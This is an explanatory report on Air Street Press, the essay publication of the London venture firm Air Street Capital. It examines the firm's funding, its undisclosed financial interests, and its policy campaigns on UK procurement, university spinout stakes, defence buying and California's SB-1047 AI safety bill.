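# Air Street Press: a venture firm's essays on AI policy and industry

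## What is Air Street Press, who writes it and who pays for it?

Air Street Press is the publication of Air Street Capital, a London venture capital firm that invests in AI companies in Europe and North America. Since February 2024 it has used Substack, a platform for blogs and email newsletters, to publish essays on policy and the AI industry, a monthly newsletter, event notices and news about companies the firm has invested in. Most of the policy essays are about Britain and Europe, including how governments should buy weapons, what share of a new company a university should take, and whether Europe can have capable AI of its own. Nathan Benaich founded the firm in 2019 and makes all its investment decisions, and much of what the Press publishes carries his byline. The firm's investments give it a financial interest in some of the policy questions it writes about.

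### The firm and its funds

A venture capital fund is a pool of outside investors' money. The firm that manages it buys stakes in young companies and sells them several years later, when a company goes public or a larger one buys it. Most firms have several partners who decide on deals together. Air Street has only one, known in the industry as a solo general partner, or solo GP. Air Street Capital's team page gives Benaich's title as "Sole Member of Investment Staff" and lists one other current colleague, an adviser on legal matters and operations.

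Benaich has a Cambridge PhD in computational methods for cancer research and worked at two other venture firms, Playfair in London and Point Nine Capital in Berlin, before raising his own fund. *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing a new A.I.-focused venture capital* (Kahn, 2020) put that first fund at $17 million in October 2020. Its backers included Twitter, which invested from its own balance sheet; Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president at Google; and Ilkka Paananen, who runs the games company Supercell. Benaich planned 20 to 25 investments of about $700,000 each.

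A second fund of $121 million followed in 2022, and a third of $232 million in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised on the third. The size of the first fund is less certain. Morgan Lewis describes the third fund as nine times as large as the first, which implies that the first was about $26 million, not $17 million. Air Street may have taken in more money for it after October 2020, which would explain the difference, but neither account mentions this.

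The firm's investors have changed as its funds have grown. In its announcement of the third fund, Air Street Press lists the backers as US university endowments, foundations, hospitals and institutional investment platforms. The firm will invest $500,000 to $15 million in early rounds and up to $25 million in a few companies that are more mature, so one of its larger investments could exceed the size Kahn reported for the whole first fund.

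Venture managers usually earn an annual fee of around 2% of the money committed, plus "carried interest", a cut of around 20% of the profits once investors have their money back. Air Street did not disclose its terms in its announcement, but on the usual ones, $232 million would bring in about $4.6 million a year in fees. If the fund tripled its investors' money, the profit would be $464 million and the carried interest about $93 million, with no other investing partner to share it. That larger sum depends on the price at which the holdings are eventually sold, which a change in the law or in what a defence ministry buys can affect.

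Readers do not seem to pay for this writing. Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2025) lists Air Street Capital Management Ltd. as the copyright holder, and the welcome post mentions no subscription price or advertisers, so the firm presumably bears the cost. It is fairly open about what it gets in return. The fund announcement explains that Benaich will already know many of the teams he backs with larger cheques, through the firm's network and events. It also presents the essays and "policy memos" as part of what Air Street does, including the campaign for better terms for university spinouts, companies that founders set up to commercialise academic research. Writing of this kind brings founders to an investor and gives the investor something to show to endowments.

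### The launch and the sections

Before 2024 Air Street published a blog that ran on its own code, a newsletter called Guide to AI and an annual report, and it held a series of meetups. In its launch post, Air Street Press said it was bringing these together because readers were missing things as the volume grew and because "writing and maintaining the code for our old blog was getting time-consuming". The separate feeds would continue, but Press subscribers would get everything in one.

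The same post, the Press's first, lists "campaigning for policy change" among the things the firm had been doing in public since its earliest days, along with organising meetups and sharing views on the field. The firm was therefore already campaigning on policy when it launched the Press.

The welcome page of Air Street Press lists six sections. News covers the firm and its holdings, Analysis covers technology and business practice, and Community covers events. European Dynamism is about "how to build a culture and institutions that reward mission-driven entrepreneurs" and includes the defence essays. The other two sections are the monthly Guide to AI, renamed State of AI by 2026, and the annual State of AI Report.

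The State of AI Report is older and better known than the Press. Benaich has edited it since 2018, and it is free to read. Each edition reviews a year of AI research, business, politics and safety, and the 2026 edition is the ninth. The report's *About THE STATE OF AI* calls it "independent" and contrasts it with "vendor-sponsored reports". This is accurate in that no vendor sponsors it, but Benaich owns shares in companies it covers.

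By December 2026 Air Street Press had added three subject tabs to its menu: AI compute, AI sovereignty and University spinouts. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that AI models need, and AI sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using capable AI when a foreign government or supplier withdraws access. On 30 November the Press published a reading guide to each subject, as an introduction to a topic it had written about before. The spinout guide covers the firm's original argument, the terms that founders reported and the proposals of a 2023 British government review. The sovereignty guide covers access to and control over models, and keeping critical systems running. The compute guide explains how to read three kinds of figure that are easily confused: how often research papers cite a chip, how many chips have been deployed and how much power has been contracted.

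Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* gives the firm's own figure of "over half a million views" in a year, up almost 50%. These are page views, so it is hard to say how many people read the Press. It only opened in February 2024, so a short first year may explain part of the growth.

### Who does the writing

Posts tend to use "we". In its round-up of 2024's most popular essays, Air Street Press (2024) uses both "we argue" and "I came across", and the "I" is plainly Benaich. Of the twelve posts between 18 October and 2 December 2026, seven carry both his name and the Press's. The other five, including all three reading guides, carry only the Press's name.

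Alex Chalmers is the most likely second writer, after Benaich, of the Press's 2024 essays, which include most of its general arguments about regulation and open models. Attributing any particular essay to him would be guesswork. Of the four former "venture fellows" on the firm's team page, he is the only one whose dates, 2023 to 2024, overlap with the Press's first year. The page labels him "Independent research and writing", but this probably describes his work after leaving Air Street, since the other three fellows' labels describe jobs elsewhere. In *Welcome to STATE OF AI REPORT 2023*, Benaich (2023) thanked Chalmers and two other fellows, Othmane Sebbouh and Corina Gurau, as people without whom that year's report "wouldn't have been possible".

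He had left two editions later, when Benaich (2025) introduced a team of Nell Norman, Ryan Tovcimak and Zeke Gillman in *State of AI Report 2025*. A summary file on the report's website still names Benaich as the author of that edition, alongside an advertisement for someone to build analysis, charts and slides, check facts and help publish the 2026 edition. Air Street Capital's May 2025 guide to its writing likewise features 22 essays and names only Benaich as an author, although the Press had said it wrote one of them, on data acquisition, with Moritz Mueller-Freitag, a founder turned Qualcomm product director. It is safest to read the essays as the firm's position, which Benaich endorses, whoever drafted them.

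Two people with links to the firm went on to work on AI for the British government. Ian Hogarth, who was not a partner in the fund, co-wrote the State of AI Report until 2023, when he stepped back to chair the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute later that year. Nitarshan Rajkumar was a venture fellow at the firm in 2022, before the institute existed, and the firm's team page describes him as a co-founder of the institute. These links show that Benaich knew people in that part of government, but they are not evidence that the institute shared the Press's views, which were often sceptical of safety regulation.

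### What the Press publishes, by count

The 2024 edition of Air Street Press' *Sitemap* lists 86 titles. For 2026, the *Sitemap* lists 46 up to the launch of that year's State of AI Report, and the twelve posts from 18 October onwards bring the total to 58. A few posts from just before that date could be missing from this total.

The count below is based on each post's title and, where there is one, the Press's short description. A post is an event notice if it advertises a meetup, a conference speaker or a fellowship. It is portfolio news if it announces an investment, a funding round, a contract or a product of a single company. The firm's news about itself is in the same row. Regular digests are newsletters. Policy essays are about what governments, legislators or armed forces have done or should do. Everything else, including interviews and the annual report, is industry analysis.

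| Type of post | 2024 | Share | 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy essay | 14 | 16% | 7 | 12% |
| Industry analysis | 28 | 33% | 14 | 24% |
| Newsletter | 12 | 14% | 4 | 7% |
| Portfolio and firm news | 11 | 13% | 17 | 29% |
| Event notice | 21 | 24% | 16 | 28% |
| Total | 86 | 100% | 58 | 100% |

The rise in portfolio news is the most reliable result. Excluding the firm's news about itself, posts about single companies rose from 8 to 15 while the total fell by a third. Two of the 15, on Macrodata and Perceptic, are included because their titles read like investment announcements. Without them, the count would still have risen to 13.

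The evidence for a fall in policy essays is much weaker. At least five of the 2024 ones, such as those on energy supply and copyright, could as easily be classed as industry analysis, which would eliminate the decline. The subjects did change. In 2024 the Press wrote about California's AI safety bill, open-source AI, biological weapons risk and British AI strategy. Of the seven policy posts in 2026, four are about European defence, one argues that Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty, and two are reading guides.

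The categories of analysis and portfolio news also overlap. One of the 2024 posts in the analysis row is "There is no scaling wall", an interview with Eiso Kant, co-founder of the AI developer Poolside. Air Street owns part of Poolside, but the end-of-year round-up recommends the interview and introduces Kant as "my friend" without mentioning the stake.

### The holdings that matter for the essays

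Poolside builds AI models for writing software, and Air Street was among its first investors, through the firm's first fund. Poolside is an open-weight developer, meaning that it publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. According to Air Street Press' *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1*, the company released the weights of that coding model 60 days after starting to train it. Black Forest Labs, which makes image and video models, is also an open-weight developer. Air Street joined its $300 million funding round in 2025, and the firm's review of that year credits Black Forest Labs' open models with more than 400 million downloads. Air Street Press' *FLUX 3*, which describes the company's new model, does disclose the investment, calling Black Forest Labs "an Air Street portfolio company". Air Street has also invested in Odyssey, which develops models for interactive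 simulated video, and Profluent, which develops models for designing proteins.

Benaich also has financial interests outside the funds. Air Street Capital's portfolio list has a "pre-Air Street" group that includes Lambda and Crusoe, two American companies that build data centres for AI, as well as the self-driving company Wayve and the voice company ElevenLabs. His year-end review calls these "my angel and pre-Air Street portfolio" (an angel invests their own money in start-ups). Any gain from these investments would not necessarily pass through an Air Street fund, but they matter for what the Press publishes about compute.

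Readers cannot check all of the firm's financial interests, because it does not name every company it invests in. In April 2026 its portfolio list had six entries marked "Unannounced", with only a few words on what each company did. One was "Frontier evals (USA)", presumably a company that tests the most capable AI models, which would gain customers if rules required such testing. Venture firms often keep early investments quiet for ordinary competitive reasons, and nothing suggests that this investment influenced an essay.

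Air Street's defence holdings have grown fastest. Its first fund invested in Modern Intelligence, an American company. Its second backed Delian Alliance Industries, which makes autonomous systems that detect and strike targets, and Polar Mist, which makes unmanned vessels. In 2026, Air Street led a $60 million round in Alta Ares, a French company whose software and interceptors bring down drones, and invested in STARK, a German maker of attack drones. Companies like these sell mainly to governments. Air Street Press's *STARK raises €500M to build Europe's next defense prime* presents a German framework agreement worth up to €2.8 billion as a landmark for the company.

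These announcements make a policy argument and an investment case together. In a passage of Air Street Press' *Alta Ares* headed "From argument to action", Benaich recalls urging European governments in the *Financial Times* in 2023 to take defence innovation seriously. He then says he spent a year looking for the company that could put that argument into practice in air defence. By this account, he held the view before he held shares in Alta Ares. He now has both, and his companies need the same buyers he wants to reform.

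## What does it want the British state and European defence ministries to do for start-ups?

Air Street set out its requests to the British government most fully in August 2024. The new Labour government had just asked Matt Clifford, chair of the state research agency ARIA, to write a plan for using AI to raise growth and productivity. Alex Chalmers attended a roundtable for Clifford's review at 10 Downing Street. The firm then sent Clifford a written submission and published it on Air Street Press as *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition*.

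The submission calls for the state to buy from start-ups instead of investing in them, and for universities to take much smaller stakes in the companies their researchers start. It also calls for public venture capital money to go to new fund managers, and for the government to bring back a national supercomputer it had just cancelled and let young companies use it. Most of this was already in Air Street Press' *Real talk: UK Seriousness*, written the day after the March 2024 budget. In that essay, the firm complained that ministers wanted a technology industry that needed little money up front, no institutional change and no risk.

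### Buying instead of investing

The firm objects to public investment because it thinks governments choose companies badly. A start-up's first large venture round is usually its Series A, and the next is its Series B. The firm argues that a company that still needs a government shareholder at Series B has probably failed to find customers, and that the state should let it fail or be bought. In its submission, the firm proposes ending direct state investment after Series A and, until then, limiting it to companies with a clear tie to national security.

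Selling to government is hard for a small company because a bid can take more than a year of its managers' and engineers' time, often for a pilot or small grant that leads to nothing larger. The submission cites the Ministry of Defence as an example of things getting worse, because it had lowered the level at which spending needs a minister's approval from £2 million to £50,000.

The proposed remedy is a staged contest. If ten companies offered scan-reading software to a hospital system, officials would test a basic working version from each, drop the weakest after each round and tell the rest what to improve. They would pay each company according to how many rounds it lasted, with nothing for those eliminated in the first. The winner would get a contract for several years instead of another pilot.

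The submission puts government spending at about 45% of GDP to show how much is at stake. That is roughly right for all public spending, but most of it goes on pensions, benefits, public-sector wages and debt interest, which no start-up can bid for. Ministers usually put public procurement at around £400 billion a year, about a third of public spending and 15% of GDP, and much of that pays for medicines, building work and social care. The argument still holds with the smaller figure, because the state is the country's biggest customer, as the firm had written in March.

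### What a university should own

A researcher who starts a company based on university research usually needs a licence from the university's technology transfer office, which asks for shares or royalties in return. Benaich criticised the British system in a *Financial Times* article in May 2021, which he expanded into Air Street Press' *Rewriting the European spinout playbook*. He argued that founders cannot take the deal to a rival office, and that many British offices push for money early because they are separate companies that have to support themselves financially. He put the typical British university's stake above 25%, compared with 0 to 5% at American universities such as MIT and Stanford.

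He proposes a standard contract instead, the Simple Agreement to Spinout. The university chooses one of three options: 1–5% of the shares, 1% of what the owners receive when they sell the company or list it on a stock market, or a 1% royalty on sales, which is available only for a clearly identified drug or medical device. The 2021 version adds a one-off payment of $25,000 per patent to all three options. The 2024 version sets the payment at £20,000 and seems to attach it only to the second option.

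The table below shows what a university would receive if the company sold for £100 million. Growing companies normally issue new shares to investors, which dilutes existing holders, so the last column assumes the company sells a fifth of itself in each of three funding rounds.

| University's terms | No dilution | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% stake | £25M | £12.8M |
| 10% stake | £10M | £5.1M |
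| 5% stake | £5M | £2.6M |
| 1% stake | £1M | £0.5M |
| 1% exit fee | £1M plus £20,000 per patent | £1M plus £20,000 per patent |

The gap between 25% and 5% is very large for a founder, and for any investor who buys in later.

Benaich launched Spinout.fyi in 2021 to collect the deal terms that universities did not publish, and founders of hundreds of spinouts contributed. His essay describes an Oxford company, built on a student's doctoral work, that gave up 75% of its shares at the start: 50% to the university and 25% to an academic adviser who would not take an active part. It also owed a 6% royalty on revenue. A software company at Imperial College London began negotiations with the university's stake at 50% and got it down to 10% after many months. But founders with a grievance have more reason to fill in a survey, and Benaich chose the cases, so this is better evidence of how bad terms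 could get than of what was normal.

The evidence that these terms ruin companies is weaker. *Real talk on funding gaps* blames universities for the failure of more than 95% of spinouts to raise over £25 million. Most start-ups of any kind never raise that much, so the figure means little without a comparison group.

Technology transfer offices argue that first-time founders need their advice, contacts and introductions to investors, and that universities deserve a larger share of companies they have supported more. Benaich (2023) responded in *Spinout FAQ* that founders are overwhelmingly unhappy with that support.

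Irene Tracey, vice-chancellor of Oxford, and Andrew Williamson, who runs the venture firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, wrote the government's independent review of university spin-outs, which reported in November 2023. They recommended faster deals, more openness about terms and lower university stakes. Science|Business' *UK universities to take lower stakes in spin-outs following independent review* explains that the working standard was 25% for companies that depend heavily on university intellectual property and 10% or less for the rest.

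When the review was published, Benaich wrote for Air Street Press that it was a "big win" and included many of his proposals. Nine months later, the submission described the review's equity terms as too generous to universities and likely to leave promising companies "essentially uninvestable". The review accepted much of his diagnosis, but its 25% standard is five times the top of his range. The submission also objects that the equity figures came from TenU, a group of university technology transfer offices, and that universities were free to ignore them.

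Global Venturing reported a year after the review that 49 institutions had adopted its terms. Williamson called the focus on equity "myopic". UKRI, the main public funder of research, set expectations in 2024 for universities to follow the review's key recommendations, according to Oxford Brookes University's *Spinout Company Policy*. That is milder than the funding penalties Air Street wants. A legal paper by Anderson (2023), written for a policy unit at Cambridge, suggested that government could instead standardise the contracts under which public bodies pay for research.

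The case for the firm's influence is also strongest here. Science|Business reported that lobbying by a small, vocal group of investors and founders, led by Benaich, had prompted the review.

### Public money for new fund managers

The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invests public money in venture funds. In 2024 it did not accept solo general partners, according to the firm's submission. The firm asks for a programme with looser rules on team size, and wants new managers to be able to secure 20% of a fund from the Bank within six months. It also wants venture funds exempted from some reporting rules, because it estimates that compliance costs a small British fund £100,000 a year and an American one $30,000.

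In its most generous proposal, Air Street wants the government to supply the money for small funds to keep their stakes in companies whenever a leading American firm has led the Series A or B round. A fund that owns 10% of a company usually has the right to buy enough of each new round to keep its 10%, but small funds often cannot afford to. The fund's manager would run the government's investment and take carried interest, usually 20% of the profit. If £2 million of public money tripled, the manager would earn £800,000 of the £4 million profit without having put up the capital. Officials would not speak to the company or do their own checks.

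This is hard to reconcile with the first demand, that ministers should not invest directly after Series A, because it would put public money into Series B rounds through a private manager who takes a fifth of the profit. The firm could answer that an experienced American investor has already set the price and vetted the company. That is a real safeguard, but it doesn't explain why taxpayers should invest at all.

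Air Street is itself a solo GP firm, which it does not mention in the submission when it asks for help for solo GPs. Clifford very likely knew, but other readers of the Press might not. The firm would have gained less from the new-manager programme than it first appears, because it also proposed that managers do without state support once they had a record over one or two funds, and Air Street had raised two by then. The money for later rounds had no such cut-off.

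The proposals also fit awkwardly with the firm's earlier writing on the funding gap, the common claim that British companies run short of domestic capital as they grow. *Real talk on funding gaps* rejects this claim because British venture firms were holding $18 billion of unspent money, twice as much as five years earlier. The firm argues that most companies that fail at this stage should fail, and that rescuing them ties up talented people.

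The $18 billion shows that venture firms had money, but not that they would spend it in Britain or at the stage where companies were looking for it. Funds also keep part of their cash in reserve for companies they have already invested in. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that their organisation had measured a gap of £2 million to £10 million when companies seek their first institutional round. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* places the shortage later, at the growth stage. If the witness is right, the early gap supports Air Street's programme for new managers but undermines its claim that Britain has no funding gap.

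### A supercomputer that start-ups can use

The submission calls Labour's recent cancellation of a planned supercomputer at Edinburgh "short-sighted and wrong". In March, however, the firm had complained that most of a £1.5 billion computing budget seemed to be going to one facility there that entrepreneurs would not be able to use. It wanted a large machine with quick access for companies that had not yet reached Series B.

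Start-ups need quick access to these machines because a team may need a lot of computing for a short time, to test whether its model improves with scale before it pays for a full training run. If the application takes months, the team will have given up or gone elsewhere. Air Street suggested that officials rely on outside signs of quality, such as a team's publications, instead of running their own assessment.

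It also suggested that a private company might run the cluster better than the government, and named CoreWeave and Crusoe. Benaich has invested in Crusoe outside the funds. He probably already had a stake in 2024, but the submission does not mention one.

### What the government did

Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Government, 2025), published in January, agrees with Air Street on how government should buy from start-ups. It recommends quick money for small pilots, with more controls as the sums grow, and payment to start-ups for "the rounds they make it through". Its advice on investing is almost the reverse of what the firm wanted. It proposes a unit called UK Sovereign AI that would invest public money directly in companies and try to create national champions.

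Ministers accepted both, but their promise on buying was weak. The technology department agreed only to "scope and understand options" for staged procurement in the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of 50 actions. Some of those commitments were only to look into something, so the count overstates how much has changed for a company trying to sell to a department. The report describes faster tenders and a single point of contact for suppliers, but not payment by round.

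The government has moved furthest on compute. The Isambard-AI supercomputer at Bristol opened in July 2025, and Edinburgh is to get a national supercomputer after all, with £750 million of public money. According to the UK Government's infographic on the plan (2026), British AI capacity was 21 exaFLOPs in 2025, up from 2 a year earlier (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second).

The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million and, according to Travers Smith, intends to lead investment rounds. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital. Anglofuturism, a podcast that interviewed him, described his task as making the state behave "a little more like an investor", which differs from what Air Street had in mind. Entrepreneur UK's *Bank on It* reports that the British Business Bank is preparing to raise outside capital for the first time.

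| Air Street's demand | Action Plan, January 2025 | Progress report, January 2026 | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, paid contests ending in real contracts | Recommends staged buying and pay by round | Tenders meant to produce regional-scale products in six months | Faster defence contracts for new suppliers (see below) |
| No direct state investment after Series A | Recommends a unit that invests directly | Up to £500M for the Sovereign AI Unit | Unit intends to lead rounds |
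| Mandatory low university stakes | Not covered | Not covered | 49 institutions adopted the 2023 review's higher terms |
| Public money for new and solo managers | Not covered | Not covered | Bank seeks outside capital, which does not settle whether solo managers qualify |
| National supercomputer with fast access | Public AI compute to grow at least 20-fold by 2030 | Isambard-AI open, £750M for Edinburgh, free access for start-ups | Target of 420 exaFLOPs by 2030 |

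The best hint that the submission caused any of this is the line on paying start-ups, because the submission also mentions "how many rounds they make it through". Clifford had invited the document and could easily have taken the idea from it. But his plan cites Cabinet Office guidance for that line, and its footnotes credit the Startup Coalition and the Tony Blair Institute elsewhere but never Air Street. Many researchers and companies wanted the same thing on compute, so agreement there is weak evidence of influence.

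### The same argument in defence

Benaich made the procurement argument about defence before he made it about AI. The earliest example in the Press's archive is his *Financial Times* article of 24 May 2023, *European governments need to start taking defence innovation seriously*. Later that year the firm published a study of European defence buying, which Air Street Press introduced by claiming that a handful of established contractors had captured the system. The firm concluded from British purchasing data that the Ministry of Defence had become more dependent on these large contractors, known as primes, despite the ministry's claims to the contrary. It called programmes for start-ups "innovation theater" that rarely led to real orders. The page introducing the study also invites founders of defence companies to get in touch, so it was also a way of finding investments.

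"UK defence and dynamism" followed in autumn 2024, and that year the firm also made an invited submission to the government's Strategic Defence Review. When the review appeared in June 2025, Air Street Press' *Britain's Defence Strategy* (2025) welcomed much of it. The ministry promised a new innovation body with at least £400 million, 10% of the equipment budget for new technology, and contracts for novel equipment in as little as three months. The firm wrote that several of these measures echoed or adopted its own proposals, but it was disappointed that the ministry had not created an independent buying agency or curbed the role of the prime contractors.

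It also criticised the lack of a state fund able to take "patient equity risk" in defence companies. Ten months earlier it had told Clifford that government was a poor direct investor and should take only very early stakes, and only where national security was at issue. The essay does not explain the change, though defence may deserve an exception because a weapons company can have just one kind of customer and private investors may not wait for that customer to buy.

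Results since then have been mixed. Clifford Chance's *The UK Defence Investment Plan* (2026) describes a "Defence Unicorn" search offering up to £100 million in accelerated contracts to British technology firms that have never had access to the ministry's contracts. Under it, thirteen companies won contracts worth up to £4 million, according to the UK Government's *Government backing future British 'defence unicorns' as new contracts awarded*. Three other suppliers shared £3.16 million to develop cheap drone interceptors, according to the UK Government's *UK leads Europe with contracts for low-cost air defence systems*. These are small sums for building weapons. More encouragingly for the firm's case, the ministry also announced that it intended to buy a substantial first batch of interceptor missiles from a British start-up, with delivery within months.

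Between 67% and 90% of military procurement in Poland, Britain and Germany still goes to established companies, according to an analysis by the think tank Bruegel cited in *Europe's defense startups are losing the rearmament race* (Soler and Schaefer, 2026). In June 2026 Martin Coulter reported in Sifted that founders and investors were still complaining about slow procurement. Air Street's description of the problem has held up well, though some of the people confirming it are also seeking defence contracts.

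In a 2026 Air Street Press essay on weapons testing, Benaich writes that governments want test data before they award a contract, but companies often cannot get onto a military range until they have a contract. One founder asked for a slot at a large German range and was offered the last quarter of 2029. A company developing navigation without satellites found only three suitable sites in a NATO network of more than 200 test centres. A few flights at the Canadian site would have cost over $120,000. A British range was far cheaper, but so restricted that the results would have been useless.

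He wants governments to equip a few test ranges properly, publish their prices and available dates, and accept each other's safety paperwork for a weapon. Before a trial, the ministry should agree what it will measure and what it will do if the weapon passes, such as placing an order or paying for a field trial. The 2024 submission proposed the same staged contest for software, and here he applies it to missiles.

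### What the defence posts disclose

The posts about single companies disclose the firm's interest. When Air Street Press announced the Alta Ares investment, it stated under the headline that Air Street had led the round, then argued that cheap drones and mass attacks had changed the economics of air defence. The Press published "Europe's air defense gap" later in 2026, after the Alta Ares and STARK funding posts. In November its front page reported that Alta Ares had won six of the 16 lots in a NATO counter-drone contract, more than any other supplier.

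The policy essays are less careful about disclosure. *Britain's Defence Strategy* names Delian Alliance Industries as an example of a company building exactly what the ministry now needs, but does not mention that Air Street's second fund backed it. This is the clearest lapse in the defence series, because a reader would take the sentence as an outsider's judgement of the market.

The testing essay discloses no holdings. It relies on unnamed founders, including one at an anti-drone company that keeps a quarter of its staff in Ukraine, and readers cannot tell whether Air Street owns part of their businesses. The founders' anonymity is understandable because they criticise ministries they hope to sell to, but Benaich could have said whether any of them run portfolio companies without exposing anyone. Better test ranges would help Air Street's rivals as much as its own companies, so the missing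 disclosure matters less here than in the case of Delian.

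## Why did it oppose California's AI safety bill, and what does it say about open models and risk?

Air Street mostly wanted the British state to do more about AI, but it wanted California's legislators to do less. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047 in February 2024 with the backing of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on extinction risk. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to follow a written safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

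Air Street Press published *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* between the firm's June and July 2024 newsletters. The essay briefly attacks the bill, then criticises the bill's opponents at greater length for fighting it badly.

### Three objections and the bill's text

The firm objected first to the bill's definition of a large model. In the version it quoted, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. But performance also depends on how well a developer uses its computing power, so if a company used 10^26 operations to train a poor model, the bill would cover every model that matched it, including those trained with less computation. Citing Rohan Pandey of ReworkdAI on this problem, the firm warned that a big company might do this on purpose to burden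 its rivals.

This was a good objection, but Wiener removed the performance clause on 5 June 2024, so the objection was out of date when the essay appeared or soon afterwards. He also added a second condition, that the computing power must cost more than $100 million. A model now had to meet both conditions, so falling chip prices could have taken more developers out of the bill over time. Some supporters of regulation complained that the change weakened the bill. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes both changes as a response to industry concerns.

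The table compares the June text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) with the final text the Legislature passed in August.

| | 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100M | Same, but a state agency could change the number of operations from 2027 |
| Altered copies | Original developer's duties extend to them unless the change took over 25% of the original compute | Whoever makes the change becomes the developer at 3×10^25 operations and over $10M |
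| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Shutdown | Exempts copies released under an open licence | Covers only copies the developer controls |
| Checks | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with yearly outside audits from 2026 |

Air Street also objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further (fine-tuning) and remove its safeguards. The final text was less strict on developers than the June version, but a company releasing weights would still have had to judge beforehand how others might use them, and it could not recall the model if it judged wrongly. Air Street thought this made the duty unfair, though a supporter of the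 bill could argue that it made the duty necessary.

The firm's remaining objection, that developers would have to prove a negative, misdescribes the bill. The firm claimed they would have to show there was no way a model could make it easier to cause $500 million of damage, a test it said search engines and well-stocked libraries would struggle to pass. But the bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to such a model, which left out harms that someone could cause about as easily with a library. The June text also specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and the final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The essay does not mention the perjury clause, which would have been a better target for criticism.

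MultiState quotes Wiener's reply to critics that the bill put its requirements on rich developers "while leaving startups free to innovate without any new burdens". That was largely true of the direct duties after June, since few start-ups spend $100 million on one training run. His reply does not address the worry that other companies might stop releasing the open models that start-ups build on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, argued that it only held the largest companies to safety tests they had already promised to do.

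### Advice to the bill's opponents

Air Street thought the safety groups had earned their success. When legislators became worried about AI in 2023, these groups had proposals ready and made them sound technical and modest. They told officials that a rule affected only a tiny fraction of models, which was true but misleading, because that fraction included many of the models people used.

The firm also credited them with talking to policymakers directly, while their opponents posted jokes and slogans on X. An account on the blog Astral Codex Ten supports this. Someone asked an acquaintance of the blogger to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out what to say in the car on the way. A few months later she learned that the senator had taken it seriously and wanted to help, which was part of how SB-1047 came about.

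The opponents' favourite argument was regulatory capture, the claim that large companies want expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. The firm accepted that capture happens but called this a "loser" argument, because it takes too long to explain and making it means telling officials that their allies have duped them. The argument also did not fit SB-1047, because the big technology companies had not lobbied for the bill. Air Street made a similar point about GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which may favour large companies slightly but which they would have blocked if they could.

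The firm preferred the argument that governments should regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology. It is short, doesn't depend on attacking anyone's motives and includes an alternative for legislators. But the firm thought the principle was weaker than it sounded, because governments already regulate radio frequencies, combustion engines and encryption standards as technologies.

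The firm advised opponents to assume good faith, answer the best safety research in detail and collect evidence from founders, as the firm had in its spinout campaign. It also recommended proposing alternatives, such as clearer liability law or rules for high-risk uses, because legislators rarely accept a request to do nothing. As an example of a realistic win, it cited Mistral, a French AI company that hired a former digital minister and successfully lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. The advice is sensible, but the firm did not always assume good faith itself. The same essay accuses safety groups of a "sleight of hand" that they hope an uninformed audience will miss.

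### The veto and the return of regulatory capture

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called an intense lobbying campaign. According to Politico's *Gavin Newsom vetoes sweeping AI safety bill, siding with Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. This objection is close to the applications argument, which therefore persuaded the governor more than the firm's assessment suggested. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. The $100 million condition, which Wiener had added to reassure industry, made the bill more open to that criticism.

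California passed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. Wiener drew on the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB-1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require them to be able to shut models down. The outcome is good evidence for the firm's advice to propose alternatives, although nothing suggests that Air Street had a part in it. After the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, had similarly advised supporters of regulation to tailor their next proposals to what the fight had revealed.

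Air Street was less successful in predicting how officials would respond to the regulatory capture argument. It expected them to dismiss the argument, but senior officials made it themselves. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance suggested AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

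Sacks made the charge again in late 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks argued large labs can absorb these fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but businesses that run many small custom models cannot. The firm had told opponents to describe concrete costs like this, and it would be a fair point even if Amodei's motives were pure. Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially when users can download and alter them.

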